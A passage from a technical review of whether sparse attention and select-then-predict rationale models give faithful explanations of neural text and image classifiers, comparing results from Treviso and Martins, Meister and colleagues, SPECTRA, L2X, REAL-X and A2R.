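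| 1.5-entmax | Top weights | 85.23 | 93.32 | 97.29 | 82.20 | 80.23 |
| Sparsemax | Top weights | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |
| Sparsemax | All nonzero weights | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |

Sparsemax has its largest lead over softmax on SNLI, with a success rate of 82.89 per cent to softmax's 78.66, but it does worse than softmax on news topics. Each kind of attention belongs to a separately trained classifier, however, and Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. Some classifiers are easier to predict than others, and one that called every review positive would get a perfect success rate with any message.

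On SNLI, a layperson who sees only the hypothesis already matches the classifier about 74 per cent of the time, so even the best message adds only about nine points.

Only rows for the same classifier can be compared. With softmax, sending the words with the top attention weights worked better than sending words chosen by gradients or erasure on all five datasets. With sparsemax, sending every word with a nonzero weight was about as good as sending a fixed number. On SNLI, there were about eight nonzero words on average, and sending them all did slightly worse than sending the top four. On Yelp, there were 24 on average, and sending them all did one point better than sending the top ten. So sparsemax's zeros remove the need to choose a message length, but they don't make the message much more informative.

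When Treviso and Martins increased the number of words in the message, the success rate rose at first and then fell. A message containing the entire text doesn't help in working out how a particular classifier labeled it.

### What people made of the messages

Treviso and Martins then replaced the machine layperson with people. For 200 texts from each of two datasets, two annotators saw the selected words in shuffled order and guessed the text's label. The table compares their success rates with the machine's.

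| Message | Words, IMDB | People, IMDB (%) | Machine, IMDB (%) | Words, SNLI | People, SNLI (%) | Machine, SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gradients | 5 | 73.50 | 84.50 | 4 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
| Top softmax weights | 5 | 89.25 | 93.00 | 4 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Top sparsemax weights | 5 | 89.00 | 89.50 | 4 | 68.25 | 88.00 |
| All nonzero sparsemax weights | 12.8 | 87.75 | 92.50 | 8.0 | 72.25 | 82.00 |
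| Jointly trained explainer | 2.7 | 96.75 | 98.50 | 2.8 | 58.00 | 93.50 |

Sparse attention loses its advantage when the explanations are given to people. On IMDB, the full sparsemax support scored 87.75 per cent and the top softmax weights scored 89.25. On SNLI, the scores were nearly equal, at 72.25 and 72.00. With 200 texts, chance alone can shift these scores by two or three points.

Treviso and Martins trained the machine on messages of the same kind, which may be why it scored 88.00 per cent on SNLI with the top sparsemax weights, while people scored 68.25. It could learn that a certain word tends to accompany a certain answer, even if the connection makes no sense to a person.

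The jointly trained explainer makes this worry more concrete. Treviso and Martins trained it and the machine layperson to maximise successful guesses. They also rewarded the explainer for matching the classifier's internal representation, and they banned common function words so that the pair couldn't use them as a code. By the end of training, the explainer saw the classifier's answer 20 per cent of the time. On film reviews, people understood its messages better than any others. On SNLI, people matched the classifier only 58.00 per cent of the time, compared with 93.50 per cent for the machine layperson.

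People's answers on SNLI also show that they can guess a classifier's decision without understanding it. When shown every word with a nonzero sparsemax weight, they chose the correct label for 85.00 per cent of the pairs but the classifier's label for only 72.25 per cent. They apparently used these words to solve the problem themselves, and often couldn't tell from them when the classifier was wrong.

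Treviso and Martins write that sparse attention produces more faithful explanations "by construction", because the weights are part of the mechanism that makes the decision. They did not test this. Their classifiers apply attention to the hidden states of a recurrent network, so they also have the problem in the two-word example. The argument is stronger for systems that remove the unselected words before the text reaches the classifier.

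### How much do hidden states mix words?

Meister and colleagues tested the assumption behind sparse explanations, that a few nonzero weights can be traced to a few words. They used IMDB reviews, short review sentences, and newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. They tested two small networks, a recurrent network that reads in both directions and a transformer with two layers of one head each.

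They first measured how strongly each word affects each hidden state. For every word, they computed how much the length of the hidden state's vector changes when the word's vector changes slightly, then divided by the total over all words to get that word's share of the influence. They used the entropy of these shares to measure how spread out the influence is, scaled from 0, when a single word has all the influence, to 1, when all words have equal influence.

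| Network and attention | IMDB | Hockey or baseball | Short review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For a review of 179 words, the IMDB average, an entropy of 0.72 is equivalent to about 42 words contributing equally and the rest contributing nothing. A hidden state with an attention weight of 1 could therefore still depend on dozens of words.

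The networks seem to have mixed words about as much with sparse attention as without it. The average entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between texts. These figures don't support Meister and colleagues' suggestion that sparse attention may encourage networks to mix words more.

Meister and colleagues also repeated experiments that force attention weights to differ from the original ones. When they changed the attention weights of a recurrent network trained on IMDB and kept its other parameters fixed, accuracy fell from about 90 to 76 per cent. When they trained a new network with weights that differed from the originals by as much, it reached 90 per cent. They infer that the new network had moved information between hidden states, which would mean that a word's information isn't tied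 to a particular hidden state.

### Do sparser weights agree less with importance scores?

Next, they measured how well the attention weights correlated with gradient and leave-one-out scores of word importance, as Jain and Wallace had done for softmax. On IMDB, the correlation fell as they raised the sparsegen parameter λ to make attention sparser. They call this surprising and take it as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful.

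An appendix gives results for softmax and sparsemax on all three datasets. The table shows the average correlations with gradient scores.

| Network and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, hockey or baseball | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, short review sentences | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
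| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, hockey or baseball | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, short review sentences | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Including leave-one-out scores, there are twelve comparisons for words. Sparsemax had the lower correlation in seven and the higher in five, so the decline on IMDB is not a general pattern. For hidden states, sparsemax had the higher correlation in eleven of twelve. This fits what the two-word example suggests, that sparse weights describe the model's use of hidden states accurately but its use of words poorly.

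But some of the contrast comes from the way the correlation handles ties. Sparsemax gives many words the same weight, zero, while their gradient scores nearly always differ. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's correlation that adjusts for ties, and it cannot reach 1 when only one of the two rankings contains them. If the importance scores have no ties, its highest possible value is

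√(share of word pairs with different attention weights)

If softmax attention weights rank four words in the same order as their importance scores, the correlation is 1. With sparse weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), only five of the six pairs of words have different weights, and the correlation is 0.91. With (1, 0, 0, 0), only three pairs have different weights, and the correlation drops to 0.71. The correlation falls as the weights get sparser because more pairs are tied, even though no pair is ranked in the opposite order.

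The effect is severe on long reviews. The sparsemax classifier that Treviso and Martins trained on IMDB kept about 13 words on average. With 13 different nonzero weights in a review of 179 words, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.37. The recurrent network that Meister and colleagues trained may have kept a different number of words, but if it kept about as many, its correlation of 0.31 would be close to the maximum. The transformer's correlation of 0.44 is above that limit, which suggests that it kept more words.

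The same arithmetic raises the correlations for hidden states. A hidden state with zero weight adds nothing to the average, so its importance is usually zero too, and these states tie in both rankings. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the weights track importance.

The falling correlation on IMDB is therefore weak evidence that sparsity makes attention less faithful. The softmax figures don't have this problem, and they still show a large gap between words and hidden states in the recurrent network (0.36 to 0.77 on IMDB). Together with the entropy figures, they are better evidence that selecting a hidden state isn't the same as selecting a word.

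Another result is unusable as published because the reported correlations contradict the stated conclusion. Meister and colleagues asked whether sparser attention concentrates the influence of the input words on the output. They report six correlations between λ, where a larger value means sparser attention, and the entropy of that influence. All six are negative, from −0.409 to −0.935, which would mean that influence becomes more concentrated as attention gets sparser. Yet they conclude that entropy rises with sparsity. The published conference version contains the same table and the same sentence, so either the signs or the conclusion must be wrong.

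### Why the two studies disagree

Treviso and Martins measured whether a reader can predict the classifier's answer from the selected words, while Meister and colleagues measured which words influenced that answer. In the review "wonderful film", sparse attention to the first hidden state produces the message "wonderful". A reader will guess that the classifier called the review positive, so the communication succeeds, even though "film" had the same influence on the output.

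A message can also leave out the classifier's main reason. Suppose positive reviews in the training data used the word "film" more often than "movie", and the classifier relied mainly on that difference. The message "wonderful" would still let the reader predict the classifier's answers on most reviews. The reader would go wrong only on unusual texts, such as a review that describes a "wonderful movie".

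Communication success is therefore closer to a test of plausibility, which is how Treviso and Martins describe it. It is still useful to someone who needs a quick summary of what a classifier probably answered. An auditor looking for a hidden reliance on the word "film" needs a test of which words drove the decision.

Importance scores are an imperfect standard too, as Meister and colleagues acknowledge. They call their analysis preliminary and recommend further tests, including the ERASER benchmark. They conclude that nobody should assume without concrete evidence that sparse attention makes a model more interpretable.

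### When the decisive part of the input is known

Disputes over importance scores would matter less if researchers knew in advance which part of the input determines the correct answer. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy built such tasks in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022). Each input is a mosaic of segments, one of which determines the label while the rest are background. A focus network scores each segment, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. The segments don't mix before attention, so the problem in the two-word example cannot arise.

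The measure is the share of mosaics in which the decisive segment gets the highest score. The network must learn where to attend from only the mosaics and their labels, which don't mark the decisive segment.

A model can classify perfectly without focusing on the segment that determines the class. In one example with three classes and nine segments, the trained model had 100 per cent accuracy but gave the decisive segment the highest score only about 67 per cent of the time. Its focus network scored segments from the second class below the background. For inputs of that class, attention therefore went mostly to background segments, and the classifying network learned to treat the resulting average as a sign of the second class. There was a simple solution that focused correctly on all three classes, but gradient descent did not find it.

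Sparsemax would not necessarily prevent this. It could give one background segment a weight of 1 and the decisive segment a weight of 0. The classifying network would then receive only background and correctly predict "second class". But replacing the decisive segment with one from the first class would shift the attention to that segment and change the prediction. So even without mixing, a part of the input with zero weight can influence the decision, because its score helps determine where the attention goes.

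In another example, the classifying network could recognise the class from an even average of all nine segments. Training therefore did little to steer the focus network towards the relevant segments, and it gave more weight to background segments for three of six classes. Sparsemax also gives equal weights to equal scores, so it doesn't rule out this case either.

Pandey and colleagues nevertheless found that training methods designed to encourage sparsity improved interpretability by their measure. This is encouraging, but their tasks suit sparse attention unusually well because only one segment of each mosaic matters. In a film review, the evidence may be spread over many words.

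### Do sparse weights match the words people choose?

For natural text, researchers can compare the words a model selects with those that people mark as reasons. Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020) did this in *Rationalizing Text Matching* with two datasets from ERASER. They used e-SNLI, which adds highlighted words to the SNLI sentence pairs, and MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions in which people had highlighted sentences. Their networks align parts of one text with parts of another, such as words in the premise with words in the hypothesis.

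The table gives the share of words each method selected and how closely those words matched the ones people marked. The agreement score, F1, combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. Its maximum is 100.

| Method | Words selected, e-SNLI (%) | F1, e-SNLI | Words selected, MultiRC (%) | F1, MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 37.9 | 32.2 | 44.7 | 21.3 |
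| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 33.0 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 18.2 |
| Softmax, T = 0.01 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 17.3 |
| Sparsemax | 12.5 | 17.2 | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Optimal transport, three alignments | 29.6 | 39.8 | 24.6 | 37.3 |

Sparsemax's selections matched the words that people marked much less closely than softmax's did on e-SNLI, and about as closely on MultiRC. Part of the gap on e-SNLI arises because sparsemax selected so few words that it missed many that people had marked. The sparsemax network was also less accurate on that dataset, at 75.0 per cent compared with 82.1 for softmax, so it may have trained poorly.

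Optimal transport, the method that Swanson and colleagues proposed, matches the parts of two texts so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and it lets the designer fix the number of matches. It selected fewer words than softmax, and its selections agreed more closely with people's. Selecting fewer words can therefore go with better agreement, but sparsemax did not achieve both here.

Swanson and colleagues also tested whether the alignments were sufficient to produce the decision. They reran each network using only the alignments above a small cut-off, and masked the rest of the input. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell from 82.1 to 76.3 per cent with softmax and from 75.0 to 63.5 per cent with sparsemax. If the alignments had fully explained the decisions, accuracy should have held. The loss may come from small weights that the cut-off removed, or from information that reaches the output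 by another route.

Sparsemax also doesn't guarantee a list short enough to read. When the task was to match news articles about the same event, a softmax network used 637 pairs of sentences on average, a sparsemax network used 330, and one based on optimal transport used six. The optimal transport network ranked a correct match first 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 97.1 per cent for sparsemax.

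The selection can also change from one training run to the next. *SPECTRA* (2021) compared the words that sparsemax selected with human annotations on two datasets. The average F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.48 on one dataset (0.41 to 0.55 across runs) and 0.17 on the other (0.07 to 0.31). The annotators had marked whole sentences, which puts a method that picks individual words at a disadvantage. But the annotations were the same for every run, so they don't explain the variation. Someone who treats the selected words as the reasons for a decision would get different reasons from networks that differ only in their random starting point.

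### Do sparse weights match where people look?

For images, a network's attention can be compared with human attention. To map where people looked, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed them a blurred image with a question about it and let them sharpen the regions they needed to answer. Networks of the time did not seem to attend to the same regions.

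Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, used these maps to compare softmax, sparsemax and a new variant, TVmax. Sparsemax often selects scattered patches and so misses parts of an object. TVmax penalises differences between the weights of adjacent regions, which favours compact areas. Like fusedmax for text, it is equivalent to smoothing the scores and then applying sparsemax.

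| Attention | Rank correlation with human attention | Distance from human attention (Jensen–Shannon) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.33 | 0.64 | 70.56 |
| Sparsemax | 0.32 | 0.66 | 70.40 |
| TVmax | 0.37 | 0.62 | 70.70 |

Sparsemax attention resembled human attention slightly less than softmax attention did on both measures. Only TVmax resembled it more than softmax, so the improvement comes from selecting connected regions and not from zero weights alone. All three differences in accuracy are small.

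*Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms* (2021) supports the same conclusion, using networks that spread attention over smooth areas of the image instead of separate patches. On the same maps, the distance from human attention was 0.64 for ordinary softmax, 0.59 for attention with a single smooth peak, and lower still for attention with several peaks.

Pandey and colleagues made a related measurement in a captioning network. They compared its softmax attention with boxes people had drawn around the objects it named, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The full weights scored 0.54. Keeping only the top 20 of the 196 patches, with equal weights, lowered the score to 0.43, and a random choice of 20 patches scored 0.24. The network's small weights evidently contained information about where the object was.

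All of these comparisons with people test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Does concentrated attention explain more faithfully?

Attention that is concentrated in other ways has done better in tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) studied networks that coordinate groups of agents, such as robots, by passing information between them. Some of the networks were trained with a penalty on the entropy of their attention, which pushes the weights towards a few agents without making the other weights exactly zero. The penalty made the attention weights a more faithful explanation, ahead of two methods that search for the important connections after training. One of those methods did best when the networks were trained without the penalty.

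This is probably because the penalty changes the network itself as well as the attention weights shown. An agent that gets little attention also has little effect on the others, so a short list of connections leaves out less of the agents' influence on each other. Sparse attention lacks this advantage when it is applied to hidden states that each mix information from many words.

Heads that happen to be sparse may also be more informative. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how concentrated each head's attention was, and tested how faithful the explanations were by adding or removing patches in order of importance. The two measures had a moderate correlation of 0.39, and explanations from the most concentrated quarter of heads were better than those from all heads together. However, these heads became sparse in ordinary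 training, and forcing every head to be sparse might not have the same effect.

Zohra and colleagues applied entmax to an already trained image model and compared it with a random mask that removed the same number of attention weights. Entmax improved the model's ability to label regions of an image and the random mask did not, so it mattered which weights were removed. This is evidence that entmax removes weights the model doesn't need for this task, but it doesn't show whether the remaining weights explain a particular decision.

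Developers still use sparsity to make models easier to read. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a model for classifying medical images, adds an entropy penalty so that a few patches get most of the weight in the final decision. In the thesis *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, Treviso (2023) concludes that sparsity helps identify relevant attention heads and influential words in transformers that estimate translation quality. Explanation systems from this work won a competition in 2021 and 2022. Treviso describes the thesis's comparison of explanation methods for this task as a test of plausibility, so these results don't settle whether the explanations were faithful.

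*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) shows how sparse attention can look more transparent than it is. In transformers that summarise news articles, some heads specialised in neighbouring words, certain parts of speech or names. But with softmax, switching off any single head made no significant difference to the summaries, except for one head with a special role in copying words. The researchers could also remove 34 of 64 heads with little loss when they let the network adjust during training.

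With sparsemax, the heads scored higher on the measures of specialisation, and fewer of them could be switched off without harm. Both results suggest that each head had a clearer role. But when Baan and colleagues let the sparsemax network adjust, they could remove even more heads than before. The network could often learn to work without heads that had readable patterns, and the researchers question whether enforced sparsity improves transparency.

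## Is an explanation faithful if the model sees only the words it selected?

In most networks with sparse attention, an omitted word can still affect the output through the hidden states of other words. Select-then-predict models close this route by removing words before the deciding network reads the text. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a classifier makes the decision from those words alone. The selected words are the rationale. (Many papers call the selector a generator and the classifier a predictor or encoder.)

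Let xᵢ be the vector for word i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the selector keeps the word and 0 if it drops it. The list of these values is the mask, and

output = classifier(m₁x₁, m₂x₂, …, mₙxₙ)

A dropped word becomes a vector of zeros. If the selector keeps "wonderful" and "funny" in the film review, the classifier receives the same input whatever the other two words are, so replacing them can't change the output as long as the mask stays the same. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion".

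The guarantee covers only the classifier. The selector reads every word, so replacing "film" with "trailer" might make it drop "funny", which could change the decision. An unselected word can therefore still affect the output, but only by changing which words are selected. The rationale doesn't explain why the selector chose those words, and the selector is usually a neural network as hard to understand as the classifier.

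### Learning what to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design. Their selector computes a probability of keeping each word and draws a mask at random. A review of 145 words, the average length in their main dataset, has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible masks, so they estimated the gradient from sampled masks with a REINFORCE-style method. Training minimises the average of

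prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

Without the λ₁ term, the selector could keep the whole text. The λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. The training data contain no examples of good rationales.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed each aspect. The selector kept 14, 7 and 7 per cent of the words for the three aspects, and 96.3, 95.1 and 80.2 per cent of those words came from sentences marked for that aspect. Choosing about as many words by attention weight gave 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 per cent.

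This is a test of plausibility. Beers that look good also tend to smell good, so a model can predict one rating from a sentence about another. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

Later researchers often replaced REINFORCE with Gumbel-softmax for choosing whether to keep or drop each word. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) did so to make training faster and more stable.

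### Explaining a model that already exists

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) used a selector to explain a classifier already trained on whole texts. The method, L2X, picks up to k words. It makes k independent Gumbel-softmax draws over all the words at T = 0.1 and gives each word its highest weight from any draw. If two draws for the film review gave weights of (0.02, 0.98, 0, 0) and (0.95, 0.03, 0.02, 0), the mask would be (0.95, 0.98, 0.02, 0). Two draws can also land on the same word, which would happen about a third of the time with this review's softmax probabilities. After training, L2X drops the noise and takes the k words with the highest scores.

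A second network reads the masked text and learns to reproduce the existing model's output. The selector learns to pick words that make this possible.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to select ten words from each IMDB film review and ran the original model on those words alone. The reviews average 231 words, but the model made the same decision as on the full review more than 90 per cent of the time. People who saw the ten words agreed with the model on 84.4 per cent of reviews. When L2X selected a single sentence to explain a different model, that model made the same decision about 85 per cent of the time, and people agreed with it on 77.4 per cent of reviews.

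The model that made the original decision read the whole review, so selecting ten words doesn't guarantee that the others had no effect. The 90 per cent figure shows that those ten words are usually enough to produce the same answer, but the model may have relied on other words when it had the full text.

### Exact zeros with random choices

Gumbel-softmax weights are never exactly zero or one, so a network trained with them receives some input from every word unless it uses the straight-through step. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) avoided this in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* by using HardKuma, a distribution that gives nonzero probability to a mask value of exactly 0, exactly 1, or something in between.

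HardKuma starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two shape parameters, a and b, and produces numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The selector computes a and b for each word. The program then draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and calculates

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

m = min(1, max(0, t))

The middle step stretches the range to −0.1 through 1.1, and the last step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, draws of u = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask values of 0, 0.575 and 1. Over many draws, about 16 per cent of the mask values are exactly 0 and 21 per cent are exactly 1.

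The prediction error passes a gradient to a and b only when the draw falls strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing a zero has a simple formula, so the program can calculate the expected number of kept words and differentiate it directly. Bastings and colleagues used this to aim for a chosen selection rate. During training, the penalty on length grows while the expected rate is above the target and shrinks while it is below.

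At almost the same selection rates as Lei and colleagues, HardKuma raised the share of selected words that came from the right sentences to 98.1, 96.8 and 89.8 per cent. On film-review sentences with five classes, a classifier that read everything reached 47.4 per cent accuracy. HardKuma came close, at 45.84 per cent, but needed about 40 per cent of the text to do so. A selector trained by REINFORCE reached 42.22 per cent.

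### A selector without randomness

In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins made the selection deterministic, as sparsemax does, but with a limit on length. Leaving out a bonus for keeping neighbouring words together, the method finds the mask that maximises

Σᵢ mᵢzᵢ − ½ Σᵢ mᵢ²

where zᵢ is the word's score, each mᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the mask values add up to at most a budget B. For the film review, B = 1 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), the same as sparsemax. B = 2 gives (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0), so several words can now have full weight. Three words survive even though the budget is two, because the budget limits the total of the mask values and not the number of words.

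Guerreiro and Martins compared this selector with earlier ones, training each five times. The table gives average F1 scores (maximum 1) for two classification tasks and for agreement with the sentences people had marked. Brackets show the range across runs.

| Selector | Film sentences, classification | Hotel reviews, classification | Beer reviews, agreement with people | Hotel reviews, agreement with people |
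|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

SPECTRA was limited to selecting 20 per cent of the text for film sentences, 15 per cent for hotel reviews and 10 per cent for beer reviews. The selectors trained with REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax tended to keep either everything or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins forced them to keep the same percentages at test time. HardKuma's selections closely matched people's in its best run on beer reviews, but in its worst run it selected no words. Sparsemax kept only 3 per cent of the words in hotel reviews, too few to cover the whole sentences that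 people had marked.

The deterministic selectors' accuracy generally varied less between runs. But the comparison measures accuracy and plausibility, so it doesn't establish which rationales are most faithful.

### Where the mask has to go

The guarantee holds only if the mask applies to the raw word vectors before the classifier processes them. If the mask instead removes hidden states computed from the whole text, the remaining states can still contain information from the dropped words, as in the "wonderful film" example.

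The selector can use hidden states that mix words, since it needs context to choose well. Lei and colleagues, and Bastings and colleagues in their text classifiers, used such selectors but applied the mask to the word vectors before passing them to a separate network. A simple test for whether information leaks from unselected words is to replace one while holding the mask fixed. The output should stay exactly the same.

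Guerreiro and Martins compared two versions of a network that selects pairs of matching words to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another. In the usual version, the classifier also receives the hidden states of the whole premise, so it can use information outside the selected pairs. The stricter version passes on information about the premise only through those pairs. With at most four pairs, the score on SNLI fell from 0.85 to 0.82. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it fell from 0.75 to 0.68 with at most six pairs. Even in the stricter version, which they call faithful, the pairs join vectors from an encoder, and these vectors can contain information from unselected words if the encoder mixes them.

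### When the selection is a code

Even if the mask hides every unselected word from the classifier, a rationale can be useless as an explanation. A selector could read each film review, decide whether it is negative or positive, and keep only the word "the" if it is negative and only a full stop if it is positive. The classifier would then learn to read "the" as negative and a full stop as positive. If the selector were right about 90 per cent of reviews, the whole system would also be 90 per cent accurate.

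This rationale meets every formal requirement because it is short, the classifier uses nothing else, and it is enough to reproduce the answer. But it omits the words that determined the answer, perhaps "dull" or "wonderful", because the selector made the decision and passed it to the classifier as a code. The rationale is therefore faithful to the classifier but not to the whole system, which includes the selector.

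*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that joint training can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature per input. The length penalty, which is meant to make rationales readable, therefore also favours such codes.

They showed the problem with handwritten digits. L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy when limited to a single pixel per image. The value of one pixel gives very little information about which of ten digits an image contains, but its position can identify the digit if the selector and the classifier have learned the same code.

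To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent classifier on images with each pixel kept or dropped at random. This classifier never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn the selector's code. A classifier retrained on the selected pixels would learn the code again, so it couldn't serve as a test. Their remedy, REAL-X, also trains its own classifier only on randomly masked images, and trains the selector to find pixels that are informative to that classifier. The table compares REAL-X with L2X and two other jointly trained selectors.

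| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier (%) | Accuracy with the independent classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X (REAL-X's gradient method with joint training) | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether each selection contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

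The independent classifier is an imperfect test. Its training images kept about half of their 784 pixels, so practically none of them showed only one pixel. REAL-X also scores seven points lower with the independent classifier than with its own, although both classifiers learned from random masks. The REAL-X selector may have learned to exploit quirks of the classifier it trained with.

A selector can also get the right answer from almost no evidence without using a private code. If 51 per cent of training reviews that contain "the" are negative, a classifier trained on random masks will slightly favour negative when it sees only that word. A selector that keeps only "the" in negative reviews would then get the right answer. REAL-X discourages this because its training rewards confident correct answers. The loss is 0.67 when the correct label has a probability of 0.51, but only 0.05 when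 it has a probability of 0.95. Accuracy would not show this difference because it counts both predictions as correct.

The IMDB result for L2X is harder to attribute to a code, because the original model classified the ten words and had never trained with the selector. The ten-word inputs differed from its training data, but chance effects of that difference are unlikely to explain agreement on more than 90 per cent of reviews.

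### Leaving out the word that decides what matters

A subtler failure occurs when one feature determines which others are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. A selector can read the troponin level and pass only the more useful image to the classifier. The classifier predicts well from that image, but the rationale omits the troponin result that determined which image was selected.

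They tested this with artificial data in which one variable determined which of two formulas produced the label. Across three datasets, L2X selected that variable in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. REAL-X always selected it, but it also included somewhat more irrelevant variables than INVASE did.

### How the two networks lock each other in

Joint training can also get stuck on a poor selection even when the selector and classifier have not developed a code. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking. The classifier learns only from what the selector picks, so it handles familiar selections well and others badly. A better selection then produces a larger error at first, and training pushes the selector away from it.

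Their example is a text with two sentences, of which sentence A is the more informative. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| | Classifier trained on A | Classifier trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

If the selector picks B and the classifier has trained on B, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the classifier raises it to 20. So neither changes, although changing both together would lower the loss to 1.

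Choosing at random doesn't remove the barrier. If the selector picks A with probability q, the loss is q + 20(1 − q) with one classifier and 10q + 2(1 − q) with the other. The better classifier's loss is 2 at q = 0, 6 at q = 0.5, 7.33 at q = 2/3 and 1 at q = 1, so gradient descent that starts below two thirds moves back towards B. Yu and colleagues proved that the loss is always concave in this way when the classifier adapts fully to the selector. For any fixed classifier the average loss is a straight line in q, and the lowest of several straight lines can have a peak but no dip. Yu and colleagues argue that sparsemax has the same problem, because the classifier doesn't learn about sentences with zero weight.

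They used beer reviews to provoke interlocking in two ways. In one test, they trained the classifier for several passes on only the opening sentence of each review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, and then trained the whole system to predict ratings for aroma or palate. In the other, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, and this punctuation mark matched the review's label 80 per cent of the time.

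Their remedy, A2R, adds a second classifier during training that reads the whole text through soft attention. The selector's probabilities serve as the attention weights, so this classifier also learns from sentences that the selector rarely picks. Its gradients help train the selector, and a penalty keeps the two classifiers' predictions close. The second classifier is dropped after training, so the final prediction still depends only on the selected words. The table compares A2R with the design of Lei and colleagues. F1 measures agreement with the passages people marked, out of 100.

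| Test | Original design: accuracy (%) | Original design: F1 | A2R: accuracy (%) | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, ordinary training | 84.2 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 70.0 |
| Aroma, 20 passes on first sentence | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Aroma, added punctuation | 83.3 | 3.4 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Palate, ordinary training | 83.8 | 51.0 | 84.0 | 58.0 |
| Palate, 20 passes on first sentence | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |
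| Palate, added punctuation | 82.0 | 0.6 | 83.6 | 43.5 |

With added punctuation, the original design lost less than two points of accuracy, but its rationales became almost worthless. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a good selection. A2R helped in every test except the one on palate after 20 passes. Soft attention alone also failed there, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the classifier's gradients had become too weak to undo its early training. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) adds that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and that its penalty strength must be tuned.

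### Recent remedies

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier methods reduce interlocking but don't eliminate it. They train the selector and the classifier separately and look for good selectors with a genetic search, which keeps and varies the best candidates instead of following a gradient. Their method did better than several others on one artificial and one real benchmark.

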